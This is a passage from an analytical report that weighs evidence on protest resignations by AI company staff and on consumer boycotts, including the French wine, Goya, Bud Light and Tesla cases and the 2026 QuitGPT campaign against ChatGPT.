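| Chance that the exit changes policy | 5% | 0%: −9.6 | 25%: +14.4 | 10% |

Changing any of the four values can change the sign of the result, because the starting values put it close to zero. Over the ranges shown, the leavers' work elsewhere affects the result most.

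The value of the policy change can outweigh everything else. If the change were worth ten times as much, a 5% chance of achieving it would turn the net loss of 4.8 into a gain of 38.4. There is no agreed way to convert a limit on autonomous weapons into months of research, so two people who accept every other number can still disagree about whether the four should resign.

The example leaves out two likely losses. First, the replacements may come from other safety jobs. If they give up as much work there as the leavers take up elsewhere, the net effect falls to −33.6. Second, the selection effect weakens later protests. If losing half its objectors cut the team's chance of winning a similar policy change in future from 10% to 5%, that would cancel the 4.8 person-months credited to the resignations.

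### Studies of staff turnover

Several meta-analyses of management research, each combining the results of many studies, find that organisations perform worse when more of their staff leave, but only slightly.

Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* and found that higher turnover went with slightly worse performance. The correlation was weak even where it was stronger than average: −0.08 for managers, −0.10 in studies that measured customer service, and −0.12 in studies that measured quality and safety. A correlation of −0.12 means that differences in turnover account for about 1.4% of the differences in performance. Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht (2013) used 82 studies in *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* and generally found the relationships they expected.

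The largest of these analyses, *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016), drew on 159 studies and found a curved relationship between turnover and performance, so the same increase in departures can matter more in some organisations than in others. Some turnover may even help, by replacing weak performers or bringing in new ideas. Protest resignations are less likely to help in this way, since people who leave on principle are not especially likely to be weak performers.

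Hancock and colleagues also found evidence that turnover is contagious. People who see colleagues find new jobs realise that they could do the same, and those who stay may have to take on extra work. Contagion could turn four resignations into six or seven, which would make a threat of further departures more credible but leave fewer objectors at the company.

The workplaces in these studies resemble an AI safety team only loosely. Many of the studies measured sales, customer service or labour productivity, and where they covered safety, they meant the safety of ordinary operations. The correlations also do not show whether the departures or the poor results came first. The averages are a poor guide to what happens when a small team loses several people at once. Losing four of 20 people is close to a year's normal turnover at OpenAI, by the estimate given earlier, but normal departures come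 one at a time and leave colleagues time to learn the departing person's work.

### Studies of scientists who died or lost their posts

Research on scientists gives better evidence about cause because it can use sudden deaths, which are unrelated to how well a scientist's colleagues were doing. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, identified 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active and compared their thousands of co-authors with similar researchers whose collaborators had lived. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest for those who worked on similar ideas, and working in the same building mattered less. This suggests that they had mainly lost a source of ideas.

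If the four leavers in the worked example were stars of this kind, a drop of 5% to 8% in the output of the remaining 16 would mean losing another 19 to 31 person-months of work, several times the original net loss. But a researcher who has resigned can still talk to former colleagues and publish ideas they can use, so the true figure would probably be lower.

A second study by Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found a benefit. After 452 such deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Safety research inside a company is less open to newcomers, because outsiders cannot work on its unreleased models without permission. The benefit is more likely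 in safety research that relies on public models.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, examines how university departments in Germany fared after the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings to wartime bombing. Departments rebuilt their laboratories by the early 1960s, but the loss of people still reduced their output decades later. An AI company can pay far more for replacements than those universities could, and it usually loses a few people rather than a large share of a country's scientists. The result is most relevant to teams whose leaders attract the other members.

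### Political exits from government service

Civil servants are the closest comparison for the motive behind a protest resignation, because after an election some of them must carry out policies they oppose for an employer they cannot change. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the personnel records of US federal employees from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021). They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after a presidential election, especially early in the term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The selection effect in these agencies therefore occurs among senior officials, who have the most influence over policy.

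Most career civil servants stay when the presidency changes party. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and found no political cycle in departures from the civil service as a whole. They also compared the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Under the other party, cost overruns on the officers' contracts were about 8% higher than the average overrun. Spenkuch and colleagues attribute this to lower morale.

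That is a problem for the usual comparison between leaving and staying, which assumes that an objector who stays will work as well as before. If the four people in the worked example would have produced 10% less after losing their argument, staying would have been worth 86.4 person-months instead of 96, and the net effect of their resignation would have been a small gain. The comparison between federal employees and AI researchers has limits, because federal employees have more secure jobs and managing a purchase is very different from research. Safety staff may also remain committed to their own work even if they dislike a contract that another part of the company signed.

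### Arguments for staying and for leaving

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described the replaceability argument for staying. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation and ignores that he would be the one doing the work.

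A practical reply is that a replacement seldom makes up for the whole loss. Hiring takes months, and a job that has been publicly disputed may attract weaker candidates. The argument is also stronger for safety staff than for George, because their ordinary work is meant to prevent harm. A replacement who was enthusiastic about safety would be good for a safety team.

Others argue that insiders can influence decisions and see information that outsiders cannot. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, explained why insiders often fail to influence decisions in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence over the next, which Thomson called the "effectiveness trap". Those who did speak up became tolerated critics, whose colleagues listened politely, felt that they had considered the other side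 and carried on.

An employee can guard against the trap by deciding in advance what would justify leaving, and telling someone who will ask about it later. But influence isn't always visible. A manager who stops three bad contracts and loses the argument over a fourth will look ineffective to anyone who knows only about the fourth.

The main moral argument for leaving is that people should not contribute to serious harm, whatever anyone else does. Similar arguments arose around 1970, when American universities debated selling shares in companies accused of pollution or discrimination. According to Hirschman, *The Ethical Investor*, a book that grew out of discussions at Yale, warned that selling encouraged "illusions about moral purity" and recommended it only after attempts to change the company had failed. The comparison with employees is imperfect because an investor who sells a share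 passes it to someone else and takes nothing away from the company, while an employee who resigns withdraws work.

People also leave to be heard. The public has more reason to believe a complaint from someone who gave up a job over it, and former employees can speak more freely. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, and confidentiality terms may still apply. Resigning in protest can also do lasting harm to a career. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck reported in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that fewer than one in ten of the Americans who resigned from high office had protested publicly, and that those who did rarely held high office again. British ministers resigned in protest more often, and those who did returned to office much more often than their American counterparts.

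The best choice changes over time, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Before a company signs a contract, staff who remain can still jointly threaten to leave, and the company has something to lose by ignoring them. After it signs, the threat has failed, and the case for staying depends on how valuable their daily work is. Someone doing important safety research that few others could do then has a stronger reason to stay than an engineer whose work mainly improves the product being sold.

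### Automation and staff bargaining power

AI now does much of the work that gave technical staff their bargaining power. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company also estimated, relying on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

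These figures suggest that employees are losing bargaining power, but they don't measure it directly. A company will fear resignations less if its models can do more of the leavers' work. In the worked example, if AI tools let replacements match the leavers after three months, the loss to the company's safety work would fall from 38.4 person-months to 12. That smaller loss would mean less damage to safety, but it would also make resigning a weaker threat. A strike by researchers would also lose force if the models continued their experiments.

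The opposite could be true for a few people. Claude led the work under supervision, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review what it produces. If the models cannot work reliably without that supervision, each supervisor's absence now delays far more work than it did in 2024. Bargaining power would move from the many engineers who sign petitions to a small number of senior researchers, who also have the most shares to lose.

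The figures come from one company and may not hold at Google and OpenAI, where most of the protests have taken place. They mostly measure the amount of code or the share of tasks, which doesn't show how hard a particular person is to replace. A better test would be whether companies offer less to keep researchers who threaten to leave, or take longer to fill their posts.

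## Sales and share-price studies of earlier boycotts

Studies of earlier boycotts have mostly found small effects on sales that faded within weeks or months, even though customers can switch brands far more easily than employees can resign. The main exceptions are Bud Light beer and Tesla cars, whose sales losses lasted for years. Some companies have made concessions even when a boycott hardly affected their revenue, probably because executives feared the publicity.

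### How researchers measure a boycott

Sales rise and fall with the season, prices and the economy, so a drop after a call for a boycott may have other causes. Researchers have to estimate what sales would have been without the boycott. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in sales of the boycotted product with the change for a similar product, or for a region where few people supported the boycott. If sales of a boycotted beer fall by 15% while those of similar beers fall by 5%, the estimated effect of the boycott is a fall of about 10 percentage points.

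This comparison is misleading if sales of the two products would have diverged anyway. It also exaggerates the loss if customers switch from the boycotted product to the other. Each time someone buys the rival beer instead, the gap between the brands grows by two purchases, although the boycotted company lost only one. Sales records show only the net effect, so a buycott of equal size would hide a boycott completely.

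Share-price studies measure how far a company's shares moved in the days around a boycott announcement, beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. The result reflects all the damage investors expect, including lost sales and legal trouble. But investors can be wrong, and other news often arrives in the same week. In January 2022 musicians began leaving the streaming service Spotify over vaccine misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and its shares fell by 12%. *Rejoinder* (Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, 2022) reports that most of the press blamed the controversy, while some analysts blamed missed financial targets. On 2 February Spotify also forecast fewer subscribers than Wall Street expected, which sent the shares down in late trading, as Biekert reported in *The Spotify boycott has grown far bigger than Neil Young* (2022).

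*Consumer boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2008) lists seven earlier studies of how boycotts affect share prices. Four found that boycotts lowered prices, two found no effect or a rise, and one had mixed results.

A third method is to count how often companies give in. It can detect boycotts that succeeded without reducing sales. Like the comparison of staff protests, it misses unreported cases and cannot show why a company gave in. It may also count a vague promise the same as a cancelled contract.

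Surveys are the weakest evidence, because people often say they will boycott a product and then buy it. Sonal Pandya and Rajkumar Venkatesan, who studied 2003 sales of French-sounding brands, made this criticism in a paper quoted in the University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War*. They also objected to inferring boycotts from trade figures or share prices.

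### Two studies of French wine

In February 2003, American politicians and broadcasters called for a boycott of French products because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Two teams of economists used supermarket sales records to study the effect on wine and reached opposite conclusions.

Chavis and Leslie used two years of weekly wine sales data from Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego. They first compared sales of French wine with sales of other wines in the eight weeks after the invasion of Iraq began, mostly using the same weeks of 2002 as a baseline. Their estimates of the fall in French wine sales ranged from 5% to 15%, depending on which wines they included and how they allowed for trends.

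They then built a model in which the strength of the boycott could vary from week to week. It uses a running total of newspaper articles about the boycott:

*N*ₜ = *n*ₜ + *δN*ₜ₋₁

Here *n*ₜ is the number of articles in week *t*, and *δ* is the share of the previous week's total that carries over. Chavis and Leslie estimated *δ* at 0.86, so an article's effect on sales halved in four to five weeks. The boycott peaked nine weeks after the first reports, and sales returned to within 5% of normal after about six months.

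They estimate that without the boycott, sales would have been about 27% higher at its peak and 13% higher over the six months. This is equivalent to falls of about 21% and 12% from normal sales.

*French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) used nationwide records of nearly 4,700 brands over 22 four-week periods up to May 2003. The French share of wine revenue fell from 3.11% in the four periods before the boycott to 2.55% during it. But Americans buy more French wine between November and early January, and the French share had already been declining. When the economists adjusted for both, the estimated effect of the boycott shrank from 0.56 percentage points to 0.007.

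Ashenfelter and colleagues criticised Chavis and Leslie for leaving the holiday peak out of several models. The 13% estimate comes from a model that does allow for holidays, so this criticism does not refute the estimate. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not re-examine that model.

The choice of dates matters more. Ashenfelter and colleagues started the boycott on 27 January, while Chavis and Leslie's simpler models started it on 17 March. When Ashenfelter and colleagues used a late-March start, they also found a significant fall in the overall French share, though not when they analysed the brands separately and allowed for trends. They suggest that French sales were unusually high in February because opponents of the war bought French wine in protest, and that these buyers then bought less in April and May. Valentine's Day, when French wine also sells well, may explain part of the February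 peak.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. The margin of error around Ashenfelter and colleagues' estimate includes a fall of about 10% in the French share. Their data end in May, when, according to Chavis and Leslie, the boycott still had some months to run. A downward trend calculated partly from the boycott months can also mask some of the boycott's effect. A net fall of 5% to 10% for a few months would be consistent with both studies.

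Ashenfelter and colleagues also cited trade data to support their view. In each month from February to May 2003, the value of French wine imports was between 26% and 50% higher than a year earlier. But these figures measure merchants' orders rather than shoppers' purchases, and the falling dollar raised the dollar price of French wine.

They also describe a more united boycott, in Denmark, after France announced nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995. Every Danish political party signed a letter of protest, and several retail chains stopped marketing French products. Jan Bentzen and Valdemar Smith found that French wine lost market share there after they allowed for season and trend. In the United States, the public was divided over the war, so calls to avoid French wine also gave some people a reason to buy it.

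### The Goya boycott and buycott

The 2020 campaign against Goya, which makes Latin American food, shows how strong a buycott can be. In July, Goya's chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders and others called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters urged people to buy Goya products.

In *Frontiers* (2022), Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu tracked the purchases of 33,486 households that had bought Goya at least once in 2019 or 2020, controlling for season, prices and extra food shopping during the pandemic. Goya's sales rose by 22% over the two weeks after Unanue's remarks, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. The researchers found no strong fall in sales in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers.

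Press coverage had suggested the opposite. More than 1,500 news stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Unanue's claim that sales had risen by 1,000% was no more reliable.

Fewer people could boycott Goya than could buy its products in support, because only 7% of American households bought them regularly. About one in six people who bought Goya products in those two weeks had never bought them before.

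In their commentary on the study, Bronnenberg and Dubé (2022) pointed out that some of these people may simply have heard of the brand for the first time. Liaukonyte and her co-authors replied that an advertising effect would probably have lasted longer than three weeks. They could not rule one out, however, because Republicans may have known the brand less well and had more to learn from the publicity.

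### Lasting losses at Bud Light and Tesla

The boycott of Bud Light began in April 2023, after the brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media post. Later that month Doreen Shanahan, a marketing professor at Pepperdine University, predicted that consumers' enthusiasm for the boycott would fade once media interest did, according to MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023). Goya's experience and most earlier research supported her prediction.

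Bud Light sales did not recover during 2023. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, compared purchases by a panel of 150,000 households with those of 2021 and 2022. Sales were 28% lower in the first three months of the boycott and 32% lower in the last quarter of 2023. The fall was at first larger in Republican counties (32%) than in Democratic ones (22%), but the gap narrowed over time. The researchers attribute the narrowing mainly to shops giving Bud Light less shelf space everywhere, which left customers who had never joined the boycott with fewer chances to buy the beer.

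*The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarises a study by Aljoscha Janssen, an economist at Singapore Management University, of what regular buyers bought instead. Janssen compared 585 households that had bought at least 18 litres of Bud Light in both 2021 and 2022 with several control groups, including households that preferred other light beers. The Bud Light households cut their purchases of the brand by 34% to 37%, or about 160 ounces a month. They bought 70 to 90 ounces more of other beers, which replaced only about half the lost volume.

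Later figures measure different things, but all show that the loss persisted. Bud Light's share of beer sales in American shops fell from more than 10% in February 2023 to 6.5% in the four weeks to 6 July 2024, according to Fortune (2024). MASB's *The Bud Light “Brand Divorce” Part 4* notes that the brand's owner, AB InBev, reported a fall of about $1.4 billion in North American revenue in 2023. Everything-PR's *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate of 12.7 million barrels for 2026, nearly 20% fewer than in 2024. Young Americans were also drinking less, so the boycott probably caused only part of the later decline.

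Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated even larger losses for Tesla in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*. They compared monthly vehicle registrations in American counties before and after October 2022, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, completed his purchase of Twitter and became a more partisan figure. Their data ran from March 2020 to April 2025. Some buyers avoided Tesla without joining any campaign, so the study measures a general political reaction, not just an organised boycott.

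Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to buy Teslas, and the gap was growing until Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Gillingham and colleagues describe the gap by comparing an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic with one where everyone votes Republican. The difference in monthly registrations widened by about 0.15 Teslas per 10,000 vehicles each month before Musk bought Twitter, and narrowed by about 0.05 each month afterwards. By April 2025, it was about six Teslas per 10,000 vehicles smaller than if the earlier trend had continued. Other electric and hybrid vehicles gained almost exactly as much, which suggests that nearly every lost buyer chose a rival's vehicle.

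A second method compared Tesla sales with sales of these other vehicles within each county. Before October 2022, the gap between them had changed similarly in Democratic and Republican counties, so a later divergence is easier to attribute to Musk. A buyer who switched from a Tesla to one of the other vehicles counted twice in this comparison, as a loss for Tesla and a gain for the others, so Gillingham and colleagues halved the result.

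The first method gives a loss of 1.02 million American Tesla sales from October 2022 to April 2025, and the second gives 1.26 million. These losses equal between 40% and 45% of the cars Tesla would otherwise have sold. The effect was still growing at the end of the period, and by early 2025 monthly sales were about 40% of what they would otherwise have been.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without Musk's politics. The first method assumes that Tesla's popularity among Democrats would have kept growing at the same rate for two and a half years. But many of the Democrats keenest on electric cars may already have bought one, and Tesla had few new models. The second method allows for a general slowdown in electric car sales, but its estimate would include sales lost to new competing models if these appealed more to Democrats. Gillingham and colleagues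 also assumed that Republicans' purchases did not change, and survey evidence supports this. The evidence that Musk's politics reduced Tesla's sales is convincing, because sales in Democratic areas levelled off while rivals' sales kept rising, but the exact number of lost sales is much less certain.

### Apps, subscriptions and advertising

Digital services are more like AI subscriptions than beer or cars are, but there is less evidence on them. The campaign to delete Uber began in late January 2017, after taxi drivers in New York stopped serving Kennedy airport in protest at President Trump's travel ban. Critics thought Uber was trying to profit from the strike. Uber disclosed in its 2019 prospectus that hundreds of thousands of customers stopped using its service within days. Its revenue still roughly doubled in 2017, to $7.9 billion. The campaign may have slowed this growth, but the company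 had several other scandals that year, and the prospectus does not separate their effects from the campaign's.

Liaukonyte and her co-authors studied the Spotify boycott using card-payment data from about 1.56 million Americans. They compared the number of paying subscribers in the eight weeks after the boycott began with the earlier trend and found no significant effect in any week, and the same was true of revenue. Spotify's accounts also showed continued growth. The researchers suggest that subscribers were reluctant to lose their personalised playlists. The data exclude people who used the free service, and the study had no comparison company, so a change affecting all streaming services could have hidden a small loss.

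Cancellations of Disney's streaming services jumped in September 2025. On 17 September, Disney's television network, ABC, suspended Jimmy Kimmel's talk show over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and a campaign urged people to cancel their subscriptions. The show returned within a week. The research firm Antenna estimated that monthly churn rose from 4% in August to 8% in September at Disney+, and from 5% to 10% at Hulu. Disney also announced a price rise in September, which probably accounts for some of the cancellations.

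Uber and Disney lost customers within days, while Spotify apparently did not. All three had close competitors, so having alternatives does not explain the difference. Uber's customers had little to lose by switching because a ride is much the same with another company, and Disney+ subscribers can cancel for a month and come back.

The 2020 boycott of Facebook was unusual because the participants were businesses. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July over hate speech, and more than 1,000 agreed. Facebook's shares fell by about 8% the day Unilever, a large consumer goods company, said it would stop advertising there, but recovered within two weeks. Facebook's third-quarter revenue was 22% higher than a year earlier. It had millions of advertisers, many of them small businesses that depended on it for customers, so even famous brands accounted for little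 of its revenue.

### Publicity and concessions

Brayden King, a professor of management at Northwestern University, has argued that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. He examined more than 130 boycotts that American national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and found that about a quarter of the companies made some concession. Concessions were more likely when a boycott got a lot of press coverage, and when the company's reputation was already declining. On this account, executives act because they fear more bad coverage, whether or not customers have left.

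Some companies conceded quickly, which fits this explanation. Disney restored Kimmel's show before it could have known the full effect on subscriptions, and Uber's chief executive left President Trump's business advisory council within a week of the campaign's start. But both companies could see cancellations coming in, so fear of lost sales may have mattered too.

King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell tested part of the theory in 2013 and found that boycotted companies went on to publicise more of their good works, such as charitable donations, especially when the press had covered the boycott heavily. This is what a company worried about its reputation would do, but it also means that companies can respond to bad publicity by improving their public relations instead of making the change that protesters want.

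The sales studies are broadly consistent with King's account. Online discussion of both Goya and Spotify faded within two weeks and was a poor guide to sales. Chavis and Leslie found that front-page articles had no more effect on wine sales than articles on inside pages, and that Bill O'Reilly's support for the boycott on Fox News had no detectable effect. If publicity influences executives, it does not seem to do so by changing what many customers buy. Bronnenberg and Dubé suggested that Goya's critics may have wanted Unanue censured or dismissed, in which case sales would be the wrong measure of success. But Goya is a private family business, so Unanue had no outside shareholders to worry about.

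King's concession rate applies only to boycotts that reached the national press, and the rate for all boycotts is almost certainly lower. Journalists may also give more coverage to campaigns that already look likely to win, which would make publicity seem more effective than it is.

### What makes an effect last

The conditions researchers most often mention for a lasting effect are easy substitutes, visible consumption, and customers whose politics agree with the boycott. The table shows how far five of the cases meet these conditions.

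| Case | Easy substitutes | Visible consumption | Customers' politics | Effect on sales | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French wine, 2003 | Many | At dinners and as gifts | Divided over the war | Disputed; 5% to 15% lower in one study | About six months at most |
| Goya, 2020 | For beans, less for seasonings | Little | Mostly in Democratic areas | 22% higher | Under three weeks |
| Spotify, 2022 | Several, but playlists are hard to replace | Little | Not measured | None detected | None |
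| Bud Light, 2023 | Many | In bars and at parties | Mixed | 28% lower at first | Not recovered by 2026 |
| Tesla, from 2022 | More each year | High | Strongly Democratic | 40% to 45% lower | Still growing in April 2025 |

The best-supported condition for a boycott to reduce sales is that buyers have close substitutes. Liaukonyte told MPR News that the boycott affected Goya's beans more than its adobo seasoning, which has fewer close equivalents. Light beers taste so similar that drinkers can easily switch brands. Chavis and Leslie found the largest sales declines among the cheapest and most expensive French wines. They guessed that buyers of cheap wine care little which one they get, while buyers of expensive wine often give it as a gift, so their choice makes a public statement.

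Some direct evidence also suggests that people are more likely to boycott a product they consume in front of others than one they consume privately, such as beans eaten at home. In a survey of Bud Light drinkers, those who mostly drank in company were more likely to have stopped drinking it than those who mostly drank at home.

The evidence that a boycott's effect depends on customers' politics is weaker. Tesla fits the pattern, since its chief executive offended the people most likely to buy its cars. But Goya's customers were concentrated in Democratic areas and did not abandon it, and Bud Light's were spread across the political spectrum. Participation in the French wine boycott was highest in San Diego, then Los Angeles, and lowest in Houston, the most Republican of the three.

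Two further conditions may matter as much. Shops and bars gave Bud Light's space to other brands, which made its losses harder to reverse. In Tesla's case, Musk kept giving people new reasons to object, from his campaign donations in 2024 to his work for the Trump administration in 2025. But attention soon moves on after a single event. *Rejoinder*, by Liaukonyte and her co-authors, cites two studies of chief executives who spoke in favour of gun control, and in both the effects on consumers had vanished within ten weeks.

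Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since researchers proposed some of these explanations after seeing the results. Rival chatbots are close substitutes, which suggests a larger effect for the 2026 campaign to cancel ChatGPT, but people mostly use chatbots in private, which suggests a smaller one.

### Whether boycotts reach business and government buyers

None of the sales studies measured purchases by companies or governments for their own use. Supermarket records leave out restaurants, and household panels leave out beer sold in bars. Tesla registrations cover every new car, but Gillingham and colleagues did not report company fleets separately.

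Boycotts have clearly spread to businesses that resell a product. The Danish chains stopped marketing French goods, and American bars removed Bud Light taps. These businesses had to consider what their own customers wanted to buy. A company that uses software in its accounts department faces much less of this pressure, because its customers rarely know which software it uses. The Facebook advertisers were more like ordinary business customers, but advertising is public, and companies did not want their brands to appear next to hate speech.

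Some legislators tried to extend the boycott of French goods to government purchasing. In February 2003 a Pennsylvania legislator planned to ask the Liquor Control Board, which runs the state's wine shops, to boycott French wine and spirits. Other state legislatures threatened to stop buying from French-owned companies. According to a press report quoted by Ashenfelter and colleagues, the threats lasted only until legislators discovered how many local people these companies employed. Critics also attacked the French-owned caterer Sodexho for its contract to feed US Marines, but the Marines at Camp Lejeune kept eating its meals.

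Campaigners have had more success when they persuaded a government to write the boycott into law. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that added 10% to companies' bids for state contracts if they did business in Burma, then under military rule. Apple cited the law when it left the country that year. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck the law down because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had set.

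## App and card-payment data on the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

Within a day of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at several times the usual rate and downloading Claude in record numbers. Uninstalls and downloads are weak evidence of how many subscribers stopped paying. Claude was already growing before the agreement, and ChatGPT kept gaining paying subscribers after it.

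### QuitGPT before the Pentagon agreement

According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose group of activists started QuitGPT, the main boycott campaign, in response to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund supporting President Trump. In early February 2026, QuitGPT also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model. Its other complaints included advertising in ChatGPT, users' emotional dependence on chatbots, and the environmental harm caused by data centres.

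The organisers promised to stop once OpenAI's executives ended all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund. They thought Elon Musk's company was worse, but chose ChatGPT because hardly anyone used Musk's chatbot, Grok. They also believed ChatGPT's lead was fragile, since it was losing market share and OpenAI was losing money. They hoped making an example of it would warn other chief executives against siding with Trump.

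In mid-February, QuitGPT's website still did not mention the Pentagon. By 2 March, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) was describing a movement that had gained momentum from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Many of the people who joined in March were therefore protesting about something other than the donations that the campaign first objected to. OpenAI's changes to its surveillance terms that week may have satisfied some of them, but did not address the donations.

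### What the participation counts include

QuitGPT has published rising totals, which the press has often treated as counts of lost customers. The table shows what each total included.

| When | Count | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who signed a pledge on the website saying they had cancelled or would cancel |
| February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel, according to the press; probably social-media shares as well |
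| About 25 February | 1.2 million | People who had "joined the international boycott" |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared boycott messages and other actions |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Website signatures, social-media shares and app-usage data |
| April to June | 4 million | The same mixture |

The most confusing figure is 700,000, which is older than the 2.5 million figure. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) described it as the number of users who had pledged to cancel $20-a-month Plus subscriptions. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) dates those pledges to February and gives a total of more than four million by April. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) repeated the 700,000 figure in mid-June, which makes it look as if support had collapsed from 2.5 million.

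Some of the 700,000 had probably not even pledged to cancel. In early February QuitGPT's website counted people who "have joined the boycott". By mid-February it counted people who had "taken action", which a footnote defined as sharing the campaign on social media or joining on the website. The count could therefore include people who had never paid for ChatGPT.

The March total of 2.5 million is broader still. TechRounder pointed out that QuitGPT's website described it as an estimate combining signatures on the site, shared posts and what it called "credible app usage data". QuitGPT did not publish the size of each part. If the total includes estimated uninstalls, it is not independent evidence for the uninstall figures. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* nevertheless reported that 2.5 million users had "already left".

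A comment under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put QuitGPT's total above 1.2 million while Anthropic was still considering the Pentagon's ultimatum. So nearly half of the 2.5 million had taken part before OpenAI signed any agreement. The total never goes down, because QuitGPT has no way to subtract people who resubscribe.

The campaign told The New Arab that it had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so there was no market price to check this against. But the campaign's spokesperson said it was impossible to know whether the movement had played a part in the uninstalls.

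### Uninstalls and daily users

The best-known evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's number. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged triple the rate of the previous 30 days, so those four days produced about eight normal days' worth of extra uninstalls.

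Sensor Tower did not publish how many Americans usually uninstall ChatGPT in a day, so neither percentage can be converted into a number of people. A 295% rise would mean 29,500 extra uninstalls if there were 10,000 on the Friday, or 295,000 if there were 100,000.

Even an exact count of uninstalls would not show how many subscribers ChatGPT lost. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription. Some subscribers cancel but keep the app and use the free version. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026) said that ChatGPT was losing subscribers, but the evidence it listed was uninstalls, downloads and reviews.

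Daily use fell much less than one might expect from the uninstalls. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, to about 17% below Friday's level. Some of this was probably the usual weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Lee also reports that US daily users were only 2% lower than a week earlier.

ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3% worldwide on Monday 2 March, while Claude's rose by 10%. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large, so it gained roughly 18 times as many daily users as Claude that day.

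People also expressed their anger in reviews. One-star ratings of ChatGPT in Apple's US store rose by 775% on the Saturday, and people posted more than 5,000 on the Monday. A review takes even less effort than an uninstall, and people who have never subscribed can leave one.

Uninstalls were still 413% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower data cited in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). The smaller increase in April suggests that the reaction was fading. Both figures somewhat overstate the reaction, because more people had the app to delete in 2026.

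ChatGPT was losing share of the app market long before the boycott. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, used data from Apptopia, another app-tracking company, to report that ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, mostly because of competition from Google's Gemini. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of US daily users at 42% in February, and the next brief put it at 38.7% in March.

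That is a loss of about three percentage points in February and another three in March. If the Pentagon agreement had driven away a large part of ChatGPT's American users, the March loss should have been clearly bigger than February's. QuitGPT was already active in February, so the campaign may have contributed to both losses, but the earlier trend would explain them just as well.

### Why Claude was already growing

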